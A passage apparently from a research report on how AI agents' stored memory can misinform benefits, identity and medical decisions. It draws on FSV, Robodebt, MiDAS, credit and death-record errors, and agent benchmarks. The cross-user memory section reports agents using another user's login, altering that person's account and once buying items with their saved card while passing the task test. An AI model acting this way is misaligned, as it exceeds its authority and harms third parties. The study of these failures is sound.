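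Alternatively, the agency could keep the false claim for use in appeals and block the agent from retrieving it. This protects the man from further decisions based on the claim, but it restricts the claim rather than erasing it. The agency could delete the claim once the time for appeals has passed. The section on decision controls discusses when people have a legal right to erasure.

Tests of deletion can also fail to distinguish erasing a fact from no longer reporting it. In *MEME*, a system passes the deletion task if it recalls a fact at first and stops reporting it after the user asks for its removal. A system could pass while still storing the fact. The six systems averaged 17%, partly because some failed to recall the fact initially. But when Bao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the relevant evidence directly, it scored 86% with that evidence still in its input, so a high score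 does not show that a system has erased the fact.

### Removing a fact from model weights

Model weights hold no separate entry for a fact that an engineer could delete, and the way training works explains why. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights according to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇*L*(θₜ, *x*ₜ),

where θₜ stands for the weights before the step, *x*ₜ for the training text, *L* for the model's error on that text and η for the size of the step. Suppose *x*ₜ is a case file that describes the man as employed. The step slightly changes a great many weights, which the model also uses for unrelated text. Every later step then starts from the altered weights. Even an engineer who had saved that one change couldn't subtract it afterwards and recover the model that would have existed without the file.

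The operator could remove the file's influence by restoring a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the file, then repeating the later training without the file. This would be expensive, and the operator would have to do it for every other model built from the affected one. Two cheaper methods are to adjust the weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answer and to filter that answer out. Neither proves that the information is gone, because a differently worded question might still produce it and nobody can test every wording.

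Editing particular facts in a model's weights can also cause the problem that *MEME* measures in external memory. Jung and colleagues cite research on this technique, called knowledge editing, and note that changing one fact requires changing the facts that follow from it. A model that no longer describes the man as employed might still describe him as earning too much to qualify.

An operator that had put the case files into a small add-on module could delete the module without changing the main weights. But that would also remove everything else the module had learned, including correct facts about other applicants. A separate module for each applicant would avoid this, although a database row would serve the same purpose and an official could read it.

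## Eligibility decisions: benefits refused or reclaimed on stored facts

Benefits agencies have kept facts about people in ordinary databases for decades, and false entries have still cost people money. The systems described below were databases and fixed rules rather than language-model agents, so their error rates can't predict an agent's. But inquiries, regulators and courts have documented these systems' effects on real people, which the experiments on agent memory could not do.

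### The Dutch fraud list

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority, which also paid housing, healthcare and childcare benefits, recorded suspicions of fraud in a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). The database held 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people, according to *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the regulator's chairman later put the number of people at 270,000. That figure may include some 30,000 business owners.

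An entry contained a person's citizen number, a few fields and a free-text note. Some entries recorded proven fraud, while others recorded an anonymous tip or a tax return that a selection rule had picked out. One employee told the regulator about emails like "my neighbour has a big car". Nine times out of ten, staff didn't believe these emails, but they still recorded the tips and looked into them.

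Many entries were wrong from the start. When one directorate imported them in bulk, staff ticked the field "Fraud" by default. An employee explained that about 80% of the returns they handled needed correcting because people couldn't prove their deductions, but conceded that an incorrect return isn't necessarily fraud. Staff had also assumed that the tick would have no consequences. In the largest table, the field was ticked in about 181,000 entries, or 46.9%, though some of those people had presumably committed fraud.

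Other entries became outdated. When an investigation cleared someone, staff generally didn't record the result in FSV, so the suspicion remained. Old entries also didn't expire. More than half dated from before 2014, some from as early as 2000, because the authority had copied them from an older system. The delete function only moved an entry to where users couldn't see it.

Some counter staff could see whether a person was listed but not why. When an employee added an entry, the screen displayed how many the person already had. According to an internal assessment, one tip meant little, but two could justify an investigation. An unfounded tip could therefore make the next one look more credible.

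A listing in FSV could lead to closer checks on tax returns and benefit claims, and then to a correction or refusal. In some cases the authority automatically refused people a payment plan or a debt settlement because they were listed. Three models for detecting risky VAT returns also used the list. Staff exported entries to spreadsheets, so correcting an entry in FSV would not have corrected the copies.

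Most of the people listed never knew they were in FSV, so they had little chance to object. The authority wrote to them for information without mentioning FSV, and even a formal request to see their data would not have revealed the entry. The authority wanted to protect informants, which is a fair reason to withhold a name. But in its letters it usually also concealed suspicions that came from its own selection rules and involved no informant.

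The regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million in 2022. Of this, €750,000 was for incorrect and obsolete information, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022). The regulator also found that nobody had logged who viewed, changed or exported entries.

The number of people listed does not measure how many were harmed. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that people wrongly refused an out-of-court debt settlement had suffered financial damage. In a later letter, it expected to compensate at most 5,000 people whom the authority had selected for checks without a tax reason. That estimate relied on a sample and on instructions that an independent party had yet to approve, and it covers only one kind of harm.

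### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, aimed to recover welfare payments from people who appeared to have under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The welfare agency took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, divided them evenly among the fortnights of the year, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, it demanded repayment.

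Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in all, then loses their job and correctly reports no income while receiving benefits.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| True income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight ($26,000 ÷ 26) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit claimed | No | Yes |
| False income held against the person | None | $1,000 × 13 = $13,000 |

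Averaging understates the person's income in the first half of the year and overstates it by the same amount in the second. The errors don't cancel out, because the person received the benefit only in the second half. Under an invented rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, the person would appear to owe $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total.

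More generally, if someone works *k* of 26 fortnights at a wage of *w* and claims benefit in the rest, the false income is

*wk*(26 − *k*) / 26,

which is zero for a person who works all year or not at all, and highest when *k* is 13. The method was therefore least accurate for people who moved in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

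The $26,000 in the tax record was correct, but the record didn't reliably show the period in which it was earned. According to the Royal Commission's account, reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), the system often averaged earnings over whatever employment period the employer had indicated. The example assumes that the employer gave the whole year. With the correct six months, the average would have been $2,000 in the fortnights of work and zero afterwards, and there would have been no debt. The agency already held the person's own fortnightly reports, which were more precise, but let a cruder derived figure override them.

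In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data. It had claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly $4,100 each, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The demands were unlawful, but some of the people may have received too much, and averaging couldn't establish which.

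Anyone with access to the rule could have worked through an example like the one above. Before the Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015, the Department of Social Services had advised that the proposed use of averaging was unlawful. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, one official intentionally misled that department while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. The scheme ran until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful.

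The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. It also recommended considering a body with the power to audit such systems. The Ombudsman's experience suggests that an auditor needs to obtain the records directly, not through the officials whose work is under review.

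### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had used a similar averaging method to accuse people of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, could issue a fraud finding without human review. Suppose a claimant earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaged over the quarter, the wages come to $600 a week, so the claimant appears to have worked while claiming benefits.

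Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state reviewed some of these and found 93% of those reviewed to be wrong. The review was not an independent audit. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that the 93% figure concerns cases in which the computer system made the determination.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports a lower rate. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872 of those reviewed (47.5%). Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals, or about 4,900 cases. The two rates probably differ because the reviews covered different kinds of cases.

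Not every reversal proves that the claimant was honest. The federal labour department had disallowed averaging as proof that someone worked in a given week, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't. The 47.5% therefore includes people whom the agency had accused of fraud without adequate evidence, whether or not they had committed it.

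The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, the year Australia started Robodebt. It announced refunds of more than $20.8 million in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state also paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Renewing benefits from data already on file

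Stored data can also keep people on benefits. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and its companion programme for children require regular renewals. The federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), explains in a notice of 30 August (CMS, 2023) that states must first try to confirm eligibility from reliable data they already have, such as state wage records. If the data are sufficient, the person doesn't have to do anything, so they don't lose coverage because of repeated paperwork.

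In 2023, many states were running automatic Medicaid renewals by household when federal rules required them to assess each person separately. Suppose a parent and child have a household income of 150% of the federal poverty level. The limit for adults in most states is 133% or lower. If the limit for children is 200% (this varies by state), the wage data are enough to renew the child's coverage but not the parent's. The state should renew the child at once and ask only the parent for more information. According to KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding*, states instead sent forms to the whole family and ended everyone's coverage if no form came back.

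KFF counts 30 states with this problem. Children were the most common victims because their income limits are generally higher, according to CMS's *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023). CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) reports that nearly 500,000 people were due to regain coverage. Maryland reinstated 5,153 children and backdated their coverage to when they had lost it, according to Maryland Matters' *Federal officials warn of inappropriate Medicaid terminations* (2023).

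The stored facts in these cases could all have been true. An auditor who compared each recorded income with a payslip might have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in how the states' software combined the facts. An audit of an agent's memory would miss the same kind of error unless the auditor also checked how the agent used each entry. Because it had these records, Maryland could identify the children who might have been affected and restore their coverage without waiting for each family to appeal.

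From January 2027, states will depend more heavily on stored data to decide Medicaid eligibility. The federal budget law of July 2025 will require many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, or earnings of at least $580 a month, unless they are exempt. States will also have to renew these adults' coverage every six months instead of every year. Where possible, states must check compliance using data they already have before asking the person for more.

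Employers generally report wages to states by the quarter, but the earnings test is monthly. A person who earned $1,200 in March and nothing in January or February met the test in March. A state that divided the quarter's wages by three would get $400 a month and conclude that the person had failed, repeating Michigan's mistake. Averaging can also help seasonal workers. The law allows a six-month average for them, so that someone who earns most of their income in summer can keep coverage in winter.

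Exemptions raise a different problem because they may rest on facts a state learned months earlier, such as that someone is seriously ill or cares for a young child. Letting these facts expire would prevent some exemptions that no longer apply, but it would also end coverage for people whose circumstances haven't changed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme faced a similar choice about the markers that Australia's welfare agency put on vulnerable people's files. It recommended abolishing automatic expiry and removing a marker only when the person, or evidence about them, confirmed that the vulnerability had ended. When a fact in an agent's memory reaches its expiry date, the agent could likewise ask the person whether it is still true instead of deleting it.

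### The hearing before benefits stop

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. New York City had let recipients object in writing beforehand, but they could not appear in person to challenge the evidence until their payments had stopped. The Court reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare during a dispute may have nothing to live on, which also makes the decision harder to fight.

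The Court set several requirements for the hearing, though it did not require a full trial. Each would be hard to meet if the decision to cut benefits were based on an agent's memory that nobody could audit.

| What the recipient must get | What the agency would need |
|---|---|
| Timely notice with detailed reasons | The stored facts behind the cut, with their values and the period each applies to |
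| A chance to confront and question adverse witnesses | The person who supplied each fact, and their original words |
| A chance to present evidence and argument in person | A way to make the agent or official use the new evidence |
| A decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing | Proof of the fact from outside the agent's memory |
| A statement of the reasons and the evidence relied on | A decision snapshot |

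Suppose the household in the benefit case had already been receiving payments, and the agent stopped them on 5 May. If the agent's memory were auditable, the hearing would reveal that it had relied on an income figure from before April, and the agency would probably lose, as it should. If memory held only "income above programme limit", the agency would have no evidence at the hearing to support that conclusion.

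The man whose neighbour said he "may be working" would be in a worse position, because the agent's memory now holds only "He is employed". Under *Goldberg*, he could question the neighbour, but he has no way to learn that the claim came from a neighbour. A caseworker reading out the entry could confirm only that the agent had stored it.

*Goldberg* concerned people who were already receiving benefits, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether new applicants have the same constitutional protection. The original refusal of 5 May might therefore fall outside *Goldberg*, although refused applicants can appeal under the rules of particular programmes. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require a hearing before the government stopped disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and how far more safeguards would reduce it, and the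 burden on the government. Part of its reasoning was that disability decisions rest largely on documented medical evidence, an argument that an agency relying on undocumented memory could hardly make.

Justice Black, who dissented in *Goldberg*, objected that costly hearings would lead governments to investigate applicants exhaustively before paying them anything, which would delay help. The same could happen with agents. If stopping a benefit requires a complete trail of evidence, an agency has a reason to demand more evidence before granting it.

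### What carries over to agents

Harris (2025), in *AI in Government*, argues that older decision systems had defined datasets, traceable logic and reproducible outcomes, while general-purpose AI often has none of these. Harris concludes that governments should use only explainable systems for consequential decisions. The contrast largely holds for correcting errors. Once Australian officials accepted that income averaging was the fault, they could find every debt that relied on it, and the government cancelled those debts and promised refunds. An agent might refuse two similar households for different reasons, because it retrieved a stale note for one and an ambiguous summary for the other, so finding the first error wouldn't help officials find the second household.

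The record gives little support to Harris's further claim that established accountability processes keep the older systems in check. A rule that experts could in principle read doesn't protect people if officials conceal it or don't act on what they find. Robodebt's rule was simple enough to check by hand, yet the scheme lasted about four years and passed an official investigation. The Dutch authority used FSV for more than six years.

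Of the four cases, FSV most resembles agent memory. It combined free text, unverified claims and labels that sounded more certain than the evidence justified, and it did not log who used an entry. That also made the damage harder to trace. Australia could calculate how much it had taken from each person, but the Dutch government had to estimate from a sample of cases how many people it had selected without a proper reason.

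Agents could also avoid some of these failures. In the Robodebt example, the two records don't conflict, because a person can earn $26,000 in a year and have no income in 13 of its fortnights. An agent with access to both the tax total and the fortnightly reports might notice this and ask when the job ended. If consolidation had reduced the two records to "under-reported income", the agent would have no reason to ask.

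## Identity decisions: when the facts belong to someone else

An agent that handles claims has to establish who a person is, whether they are still the person the agency verified earlier, and whether the stored facts belong to them. Establishing one of these doesn't establish the others. The household in the benefit case could log in with a valid password and still lose its claim because the agent had stored a neighbour's income under the household's name.

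### How record matching merges people

Record matching means deciding whether two records describe the same person. A program compares fields such as name and date of birth, and links the records if enough fields agree. If it misses a true match, perhaps because someone misspelt a surname, one person ends up with two incomplete files. If it links the records of two different people, each person's file includes facts about the other. With the same fields, a stricter rule makes fewer false links but misses more true matches.

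A name and a date of birth may seem enough to identify someone, but they often aren't when the name is common. Suppose 5,000 people share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,915 days. The expected number of pairs who also share a birth date is

(5,000 × 4,999 / 2) / 21,915 ≈ 570.

About 1,020 of the 5,000 people share both name and birth date with at least one other. The real number would be higher, since names go in and out of fashion, which would make the birth dates cluster. Also comparing four random digits of an identity number would reduce the expected number of matching pairs from 570 to 0.06.

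The reliability of a match also depends on how likely the wanted person is to be in the database. Suppose an agency searches for one person with this name and a known birth date. On average, 0.23 other people will match by chance. About 81% of matches will be correct if the wanted person is certain to be in the database, but only about 4% if there is a 1% chance that they are.

False links are hard to undo without provenance, because nobody can tell which facts came from which person. An agent could make this worse when it consolidates its memory. If two people with the same name each have one modest job, the agent might summarise their merged file as "has two jobs, income above programme limit", which is true of neither. Similar mistakes can swap patients' identities or put a stranger's debts in a credit file, as the next two sections discuss.

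### Flagged as a terrorist by name

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California to buy a car. The dealership ran a credit check, and TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, warned in its report that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and Nissan would not sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

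According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the software compared only first and last names. When Ramirez asked for his credit file, TransUnion sent a copy without the alert, then a separate letter about the alert.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months the class covered, while the other 6,332 files stayed inside the company. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

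The Supreme Court assumed that TransUnion had broken the law on accuracy and considered who had suffered enough harm to claim damages in federal court. It decided by five votes to four that only the 1,853 had. It rejected TransUnion's defence that "potential match" was technically true, because the harm of being called a potential terrorist is close to that of being called a terrorist. It compared the other 6,332 alerts to a defamatory letter written and left in a desk drawer. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reports that Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the people named in those alerts had suffered harm too.

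The desk-drawer comparison fits agent memory poorly because an agent can refuse a claim over a false entry without sending the entry to anyone outside the agency. The refusal would probably count as harm, but the applicant would have to prove that the entry caused it. The 6,332 had a similar problem of proof. Their lawyers argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of their reports at other times in the 46 months for which they could claim damages. The U.S. Supreme Court called this a serious argument but wanted proof for particular people. If an agency doesn't log which entries its agent retrieves, a refused applicant could be unable to prove that a false entry was used.

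### Living people recorded as dead

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, keeps a file of deaths that it shares with other federal agencies and outside organisations. It recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found that 12,504 of these entries (0.22%) were wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). The Social Security Advisory Board had earlier estimated about 8,000 false entries a year.

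The percentage may make the agency look more accurate than it is. In March 2025, the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025) put death reports at more than three million a year, with less than a third of 1% wrong. The 5.6 million may include old deaths, since ThinkAdvisor's *Wrongly Declared Dead* (2025) describes work that year on missing death dates for people aged 100 or over. If about three million of the reports were ordinary and produced most of the errors, their error rate would be nearer 0.4%.

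Some false entries begin with a real death that a technician assigns to the wrong person by mistyping a Social Security number. Relatives, banks and other agencies also send in mistaken reports. According to a description quoted by ThinkAdvisor, SSA considers what it calls first-party reports verified and posts them immediately.

In 2025 the government also entered living immigrants in the death file on purpose. Administration officials said the aim was to pressure them to leave the country, according to City Desk's *When government thinks you're dead, it upends lives* (2025). Local offices later reinstated dozens of the immigrants.

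When a living person is wrongly recorded as dead, other organisations act on the entry. Banks close accounts, lenders refuse credit and tax refunds arrive late. Moneywise, citing The Seattle Times, reports that 82-year-old Ned Johnson lost access to his benefits and that $5,201 disappeared from his bank account. Kornfield, Rein and Natanson (2025) add that people can lose their credit history and their place on the voter roll. Lawyers told them that organisations may believe the file over the living person and even suspect that person of identity theft.

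When SSA corrects an entry, it gives the person a letter to show to banks, creditors and others. The person is then partly responsible for spreading the correction, since they have to find the organisations that acted on the entry and persuade each one that it was false.

SSA often failed to document its corrections of false death records. The SSA Office of the Inspector General identified 24,219 beneficiaries with at least one false death record between 2020 and 2024, and sampled 175 of them. In 78 cases (45%), staff hadn't documented the reason for the false record or its removal, as the rules required. In two others, they hadn't updated the payment records to restore benefits. If the same share held for all 24,219 beneficiaries, about 10,800 corrections would be undocumented, although the small sample leaves a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

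Without the reasons, SSA can't find out which mistakes are most common. It also has less information to work with if another death report arrives for the same person. The reasons were missing partly because staff followed one written procedure for living people recorded as dead, and it did not direct them to the other procedure, which contained the documentation rule.

### Facts stored under the wrong user

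Chatbots can attribute facts to the wrong person even without a matching error, because users sometimes ask about other people. A May 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, gives the example of a parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms. Weeks later, the parent asks for productivity advice, and the chatbot tailors its answer to attention difficulties it assumes the parent has.

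Shared accounts also cause this problem. If one person polishes a résumé, the chatbot may later bring up a job search when someone else on the account asks about something unrelated. Google has described a hypothetical case in which its assistant concludes that a user loves golf because he appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course, when he was there for his son.

These examples show how the mistake happens, but the article doesn't say how often. Bad productivity advice is also a small harm. The mistake would matter more if a daughter used her own account to ask a benefits agent about her father's pension. The agent might store the pension as her income and later refuse her claim. Checking her login or the pension figure would not reveal the error, because both would be correct. Each memory entry would need to name the person it describes separately from the account holder and the person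 who supplied the fact.

### Leaks between users' memories

When one agent serves many people from a shared memory, it can retrieve one person's information while working for another. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) measured this with login details in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. The shared memory held 763 past logins. In the main configuration, the five retrieved notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required.

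The agents rarely used these logins. When the notes described earlier sessions, a DeepSeek model used them in none of 60 runs. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, it used them in three of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 used them in none of 30. Frequent leakage into the prompt therefore doesn't mean equally frequent misuse.

In a harder follow-up test, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login and described it as a record from "my previous sessions". Seven models each used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt came close to an instruction to use that login, so these rates aren't estimates of how often deployed agents would do the same.

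Misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 runs when otherwise identical notes named the login's owner. A label at the end of the line was less reliable. In the harder test, it reduced misuse from 28 runs to none for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Sonnet.

Owner labels help an agent separate people's facts, but a wrong name in the label can make a stranger's fact look like the user's own. When the researchers put the current user's name at the start of every line, including the one with the other person's login, DeepSeek misused that login in 32 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 30.

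Checking only whether the agent finished its task would have missed some of the harm. In 29 runs, an agent passed the benchmark's official test while using another user's account. In one, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with that user's saved card.

Agents can also carry one user's interpretation of a question over to another user. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a clinical-database agent with shared memory. One user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. Another user later asks for a count of last year's patients, meaning the calendar year, and the agent applies the first user's definition without saying so. On two hospital datasets, such carry-over changed 59.6% and 70.7% of the answers the agent got right without it.

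Yang and colleagues wrote the conventions themselves, paired them with related questions and used only GPT-4o, so ordinary use would probably produce lower rates. But the mechanism would also apply to benefits. If a caseworker tells an agent to count one household's income after tax, the agent might do the same for the next household. The second decision could then be wrong even if every fact in the file belonged to the right person.

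### Why "identity verified" goes out of date

Suppose the applicant passes an identity check on 3 April and the agent stores "identity verified". On 5 May, a former partner who still has access to the account asks the agent to send future payments to a different bank. The agent retrieves the note and makes the change. The note was accurate on 3 April, but it can't establish who is using the account on 5 May.

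The person can change within a single session too. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a failure in which a customer-service agent accepts an improper switch of identity and then reveals someone else's account information. A stored note saying "identity verified" could make this failure more likely if it doesn't specify whose identity the agency checked, how and when.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets time limits on login sessions for this reason. Its current rules replaced the draft in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024) in July 2025. Services must periodically ask people to authenticate again, for example to confirm that someone hasn't walked away without logging out. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* gives limits for three levels of confidence.

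| Confidence that the right person is logged in | Longest session before a new check | Longest period of inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 days (recommended) | None required |
| High | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| Very high | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

Federal agencies must use at least the "high" level when they make personal information available online. On 5 May, the note from 3 April is 32 days old, older than the recommended limit even at the basic level.

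NIST's *Session Management* warns that constantly asking people for a password pushes them towards workarounds that weaken security. A session is therefore a form of remembered verification, but it has protections that a note in an agent's memory lacks. The service creates a secret when the person authenticates, shares it with that person's software and stops accepting it after a set time. Software without the secret can't continue the session. The note has no link to a device or login, and consolidation can remove its date.

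The rules also cover access tokens, which let software act for someone after they have logged in. A service must not treat a token alone as a sign that the person is present, because the token may remain valid long after they have left. An agent's note is weaker evidence of presence than a token. The agent can still record that the applicant passed an identity check on 3 April, since an auditor may need to know. But before it changes a bank account on 5 May, it should check with the login system whether the current session is valid, and require the applicant to verify their identity again if it isn't.

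## Medical decisions: labels and notes that outlive the truth

A medical record can stay wrong for decades even if every entry in it belongs to the right patient. The penicillin allergy label, a well-studied example, warns clinicians not to prescribe penicillin or closely related antibiotics, yet most people with the label could take these drugs safely. The evidence on this label, and on the copied notes discussed next, comes from ordinary medical records, not AI agents.

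### The penicillin allergy label

*Improving antimicrobial stewardship with penicillin allergy testing*, a review, puts the share of people with a reported penicillin allergy at 6% to 25%, depending on the region and patient group. In *De-labelling penicillin allergy in acutely hospitalized patients*, Steenvoorden, Bjoernestad and colleagues (2021) found a lower share, 4.6% (257 of 5,529 inpatients), at a hospital in Oslo.

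According to the review, fewer than 5% to 10% of people labelled allergic to penicillin prove allergic when given the drug under supervision. Individual programmes had similar results. *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling of patients* lists a Chinese study in which 335 of 372 patients (90%) had the label removed and a US study in which 163 of 186 (88%) tolerated a test dose. In *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care*, 84 of the 87 patients who completed an allergy test were negative. These rates may be somewhat too favourable, because clinicians often reserve test doses for people with a low-risk history. The 87 patients were also a small part of the 1,284 the clinics had contacted.

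A penicillin allergy label can be wrong from the start or become outdated. Many childhood rashes that parents and doctors blame on an antibiotic occur during a viral infection, as *Beyond delabeling* explains, so the child may never have been allergic. Real allergies can also fade over the years. An entry that says only "penicillin allergy" doesn't show which happened. *De-Labelling Penicillin Allergies in the Paediatric Emergency Department* reports that 75% of labels date from before the age of three and that people carry them through life. Few seem to get tested. In *Penicillin Allergy, Really?*, a survey of German general practitioners, 61% said that, to their knowledge, none of their patients with the label had been tested.

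Clinicians who see the label may choose antibiotics that are less effective, more toxic or more expensive. *Drug allergy* links the label to more hospitalisations, more antibiotic-resistant infections and higher costs. The label probably doesn't fully explain these associations, because people who often need antibiotics have more chances to acquire it and are also more likely to be hospitalised for other reasons.

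*β‐Lactam allergy testing and delabeling* notes that patients who test negative may still not receive penicillin, either because someone accidentally restores the allergy label or because the patient or doctor still distrusts the drug. How often labels return is uncertain. Some patients in the primary-care study had already tested negative at another institution, but their charts still listed the allergy. A hospital, a family doctor and a pharmacy may each keep their own copy of the label, and a patient who has believed since childhood that they are allergic may report the allergy again at the next appointment.

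### Copied notes

Clinicians often copy text from earlier notes into new ones. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author and half from someone else.

Earlier studies found very different rates of copied text in clinical notes, partly because they measured different things. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* describes several of them. Reviewers who read 1,891 notes from a US veterans' health system found copied text in about 20% of them. A second study used a computer to search for identical runs of at least 40 words and found them in 9% of progress notes. In a third study, an average of 54%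 of the text in each progress note and 78% in each patient handover note was redundant.

Steinkamp and colleagues think clinicians copy text so often because it helps them cope with how records work. The copied text may be accurate, but it makes one source look like many. If a doctor writes "allergic to penicillin" and colleagues copy the sentence into nine later notes, the chart has ten mentions of an allergy that one person recorded. Correcting the allergy list later leaves all ten in place, and an agent could retrieve them just as it could retrieve the leftover copies of the household's old income.

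### Notes written by AI

Language models now both read and write clinical notes. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested how notes written by one model affect another model that reads the same record (*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, 2026). They added text to the records of 300 hospital patients, then asked a model to write the account of the hospital stay for a discharge summary.

When AI-written summaries filled half the record, that account's rated accuracy was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the same amount of copied human text did. The difference is only about half the usual variation between one attempt and the next, but all seven models tested showed a small decline in how closely their accounts matched the clinician's. Having a model reword the copied notes without changing their content made no measurable difference, so the decline came from what the AI summaries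 contained, not from their style.

Liu and colleagues also added an unsupported diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to existing notes. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The models almost always repeated it as a possibility, unlike the agent in the earlier example that turned "he may be working" into "he is employed". But even a possible diagnosis can lead to tests. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be truly unsupported. The model had repeated seven of these, and the clinician thought five were likely to prompt unnecessary investigation or a change in care.

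Standard quality scores did not detectably change, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would miss the problem. The records predate AI-written notes, and the researchers generated the added text, so these rates don't show how often such errors occur in hospitals now.

### When an agent's memory conflicts with the chart

*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 real patients, whose records covered an average of 5.8 years. Outdated evidence was the largest source of error in seven of the eight. One question asked for a patient's most recent blood-clotting test result. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds, but three systems gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. A clinician who relied on that answer could set the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

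The share of errors due to outdated evidence can be misleading on its own. MDAgents had the highest share, at 79.7%, but it answered 86.2% of the questions correctly. If the classified errors are typical, outdated evidence led MDAgents to answer about 11% of all questions incorrectly, compared with about 37% for Mem0, which answered only 38.1% correctly.

Chan and colleagues then built a system that records the period in which each fact is valid. Without this feature, the system's accuracy on questions that combine information from several dates fell from 93.5% to 71.7%. All the patients came from one hospital database, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show what treatment an agent would recommend.

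A chart may still list a medicine that the patient has stopped taking, and a patient may misremember a dose. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose memory systems handle such discrepancies badly because they replace older facts with the user's latest statement. The researchers, at the health technology company Verily, built a system that stores patients' statements separately from the chart and compares the two. It flags statements that contradict the chart or add something clinically important.

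The test covered 26 patients and 675 coaching sessions, which combined real text messages with invented medical scenarios. The system found 84.4% of the planted discrepancies, and 86.7% of those that posed an immediate safety risk. Performance fell by 13.6% when the system had to extract the patients' statements from the conversation, because the extraction step lost clinical details.

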